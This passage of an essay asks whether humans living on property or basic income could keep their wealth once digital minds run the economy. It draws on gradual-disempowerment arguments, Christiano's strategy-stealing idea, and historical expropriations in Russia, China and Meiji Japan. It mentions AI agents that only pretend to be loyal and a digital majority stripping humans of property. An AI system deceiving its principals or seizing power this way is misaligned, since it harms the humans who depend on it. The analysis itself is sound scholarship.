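Oil states give the political part of the argument some support. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many have offered them generous benefits but little say in government. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one. Its government saves much of the revenue in a public fund. People may therefore be safer if they secure their rights and shares before machines replace them, though the comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its citizens to run the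 country.

Caplan's remarks about shareholders amount to one reply, although he made them years earlier and about uploads. He asked on Econlib whether anyone should feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars themselves. He thinks people who own most of the economy are in charge of it, however little they do. Hanson, commenting on the original Econlib review, was less confident and asked readers to consider how much control stockholders really have over public companies. Caplan's point also no longer applies once humans stop being majority owners, which happens in the ninth year in the example above, where the human share starts at 90 per cent.

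Another reply is that humans could hire digital minds of their own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has called a version of this the strategy-stealing assumption. The idea is that an AI system loyal to humans could do for them whatever an equally capable system could do to gain wealth or influence for itself. Loyal agents could invest as patiently as their rivals, watch the managers and lobby the government. If this works, humans don't need to understand the economy to keep their place in it. But humans must be able to tell loyal agents from those that are only pretending, and their agents must start with a fair share of resources. Agents working for humans would also have to keep them alive and comfortable, while a rival could put everything into growth.

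Hanson questions whether the outcome is so bad. He notes in Quillette that many critics would find it unacceptable for humans to lose their central place, even if they lived comfortably and AI systems had earned their positions under the same rules that decide which people run things today. He regards such fears as partly hostility towards beings who are different. This is a disagreement about values as well as predictions. Someone who considers uploads her descendants may not mind if they inherit the world, but she may still want to know whether they will let her keep her house. Kulveit and his co-authors address that question, and Hanson's argument about fairness doesn't settle it.

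The case for gradual disempowerment describes pressures but doesn't estimate their strength. Retired people today neither work nor fight, yet governments in rich countries spend more on them than on almost any other group, probably mainly because of their votes and their families. Humans who kept both would be in a stronger position than the argument suggests, but if they lost both, they would have little protection except the law.

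### Investors in Russia and China

Owners have sometimes lost everything when a new government decided it did not need them. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton have compiled investment returns for 23 stock markets going back to 1900. In two of them, Russia after the revolution of 1917 and China after the communist victory of 1949, investors suffered a total loss. The three researchers did not discuss digital minds, so the comparison is only an analogy.

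Humans who lived on property would resemble the shareholders who lost their companies after the Russian Revolution. The Soviet government took over the banks in December 1917, cancelled the tsar's debts a few weeks later and nationalised large industry in June 1918. Many of the losers lived abroad, including over a million French people who had bought Russian bonds as a safe investment. In the 1990s, Russia agreed to pay France 400 million dollars, a small fraction of what they had lost. But the Soviet government hired tens of thousands of the tsar's officers for the Red Army and paid experienced engineers well to stay in the factories, because it needed their skills. The shareholders had nothing to offer it except claims that it no longer recognised.

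China took longer to dispossess its owners. In 1956 the government turned the remaining private companies into joint enterprises under state control. It promised the former owners interest of 5 per cent a year on its own valuation of their shares. The payments stopped in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution. The owners had received ten years of income and had no way to enforce the rest of the bargain. This commitment problem makes any promise from a stronger party hard to trust.

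These losses allow a rough check on Caplan's 0.5 per cent. The 23 markets have about 2,700 years of records combined, counting Russia and China only up to their revolutions. Two total losses in that time is a rate of nearly 2 per cent per 25-year generation, more than three times his figure. At that rate, with 100 generations in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure within the year would be 84 per cent. Two events are far too few for a reliable estimate, and both followed devastating wars. But the true rate for human societies may have been higher, because the 23 markets exclude Hungary, Poland and other countries where communist governments took private companies after 1945.

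Spreading investments across countries protected people from these revolutions. Russia made up roughly 6 per cent of the world's stock market value in 1900. Someone who owned a slice of every market would have lost that part, and later the Chinese part, but still earned about 5 per cent a year after inflation over the following century. The advice to hold varied assets is sound if digital minds in one country turn against human owners while those in other countries keep paying them. It fails if the same few clans run every economy, since copies who change their minds in one country may do so everywhere.

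Investors can also lose without a revolution. German hyperinflation in 1922 and 1923 made government bonds worthless, although the state never refused to pay. Shareholders did badly too, but they still owned part of a factory or a railway afterward. Humans who lent money to digital minds at fixed interest would face the same danger if those minds controlled the currency. Shares and land would be safer from inflation, but a government could still confiscate them.

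### The samurai who lost their stipends

Japan's samurai lost their income by law, under a government that other samurai ran. For more than two centuries before the 1860s, they had received hereditary stipends, usually paid in rice, in return for military service that a long peace had made mostly unnecessary. In 1871 a new national government abolished the feudal domains and took over the payments, which took up about a third of its spending. Two years later it introduced conscription, so peasants with rifles could do the samurai's job. The state was then paying several hundred thousand families for a service it no longer wanted.

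The government abolished the stipends in stages. In 1873 it taxed them and offered cash and bonds to anyone who gave them up. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and replaced all remaining stipends with bonds worth between 5 and 14 years' income. Holders of small stipends received more years' income and a higher rate of interest, but for many lower-ranking samurai the interest came to less than a labourer's wage, and inflation later in the decade reduced what it would buy. The great lords received bonds large enough to live well on, and many invested in new banks. Poorer samurai often had to sell their bonds.

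Armed revolts broke out within months of the compulsory exchange. The largest was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, led by Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the government he was now fighting. The loss of stipends was only one grievance, since the government had also banned samurai from wearing swords in public. Tens of thousands of men joined Saigō, and the conscript army took about eight months to defeat them. The war cost the government far more than the yearly interest on the bonds.

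Both of Hanson's conditions held in Japan. The samurai lived under the same law as everyone else, and they had very close ties to the people who took their stipends. Ōkubo Toshimichi, the most powerful minister, had grown up in the same neighbourhood as Saigō. Those ties may have helped the samurai get compensation, since Russian shareholders got none, but they didn't save the stipends. The fear that other owners might be next didn't stop the government either, perhaps because a hereditary payment from the treasury was easy to distinguish from a merchant's shop or a farmer's field.

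Humans who lived on a basic income would resemble the samurai more than humans who owned land or shares would, because each payment would depend on the government deciding to keep paying. But a digital majority could also exchange human shareholdings for bonds on terms it set, as Japan's government did with samurai stipends. The first offer might be generous, but humans would then hold promises instead of property. If a later government broke those promises, humans would have less chance of resisting than Saigō had.
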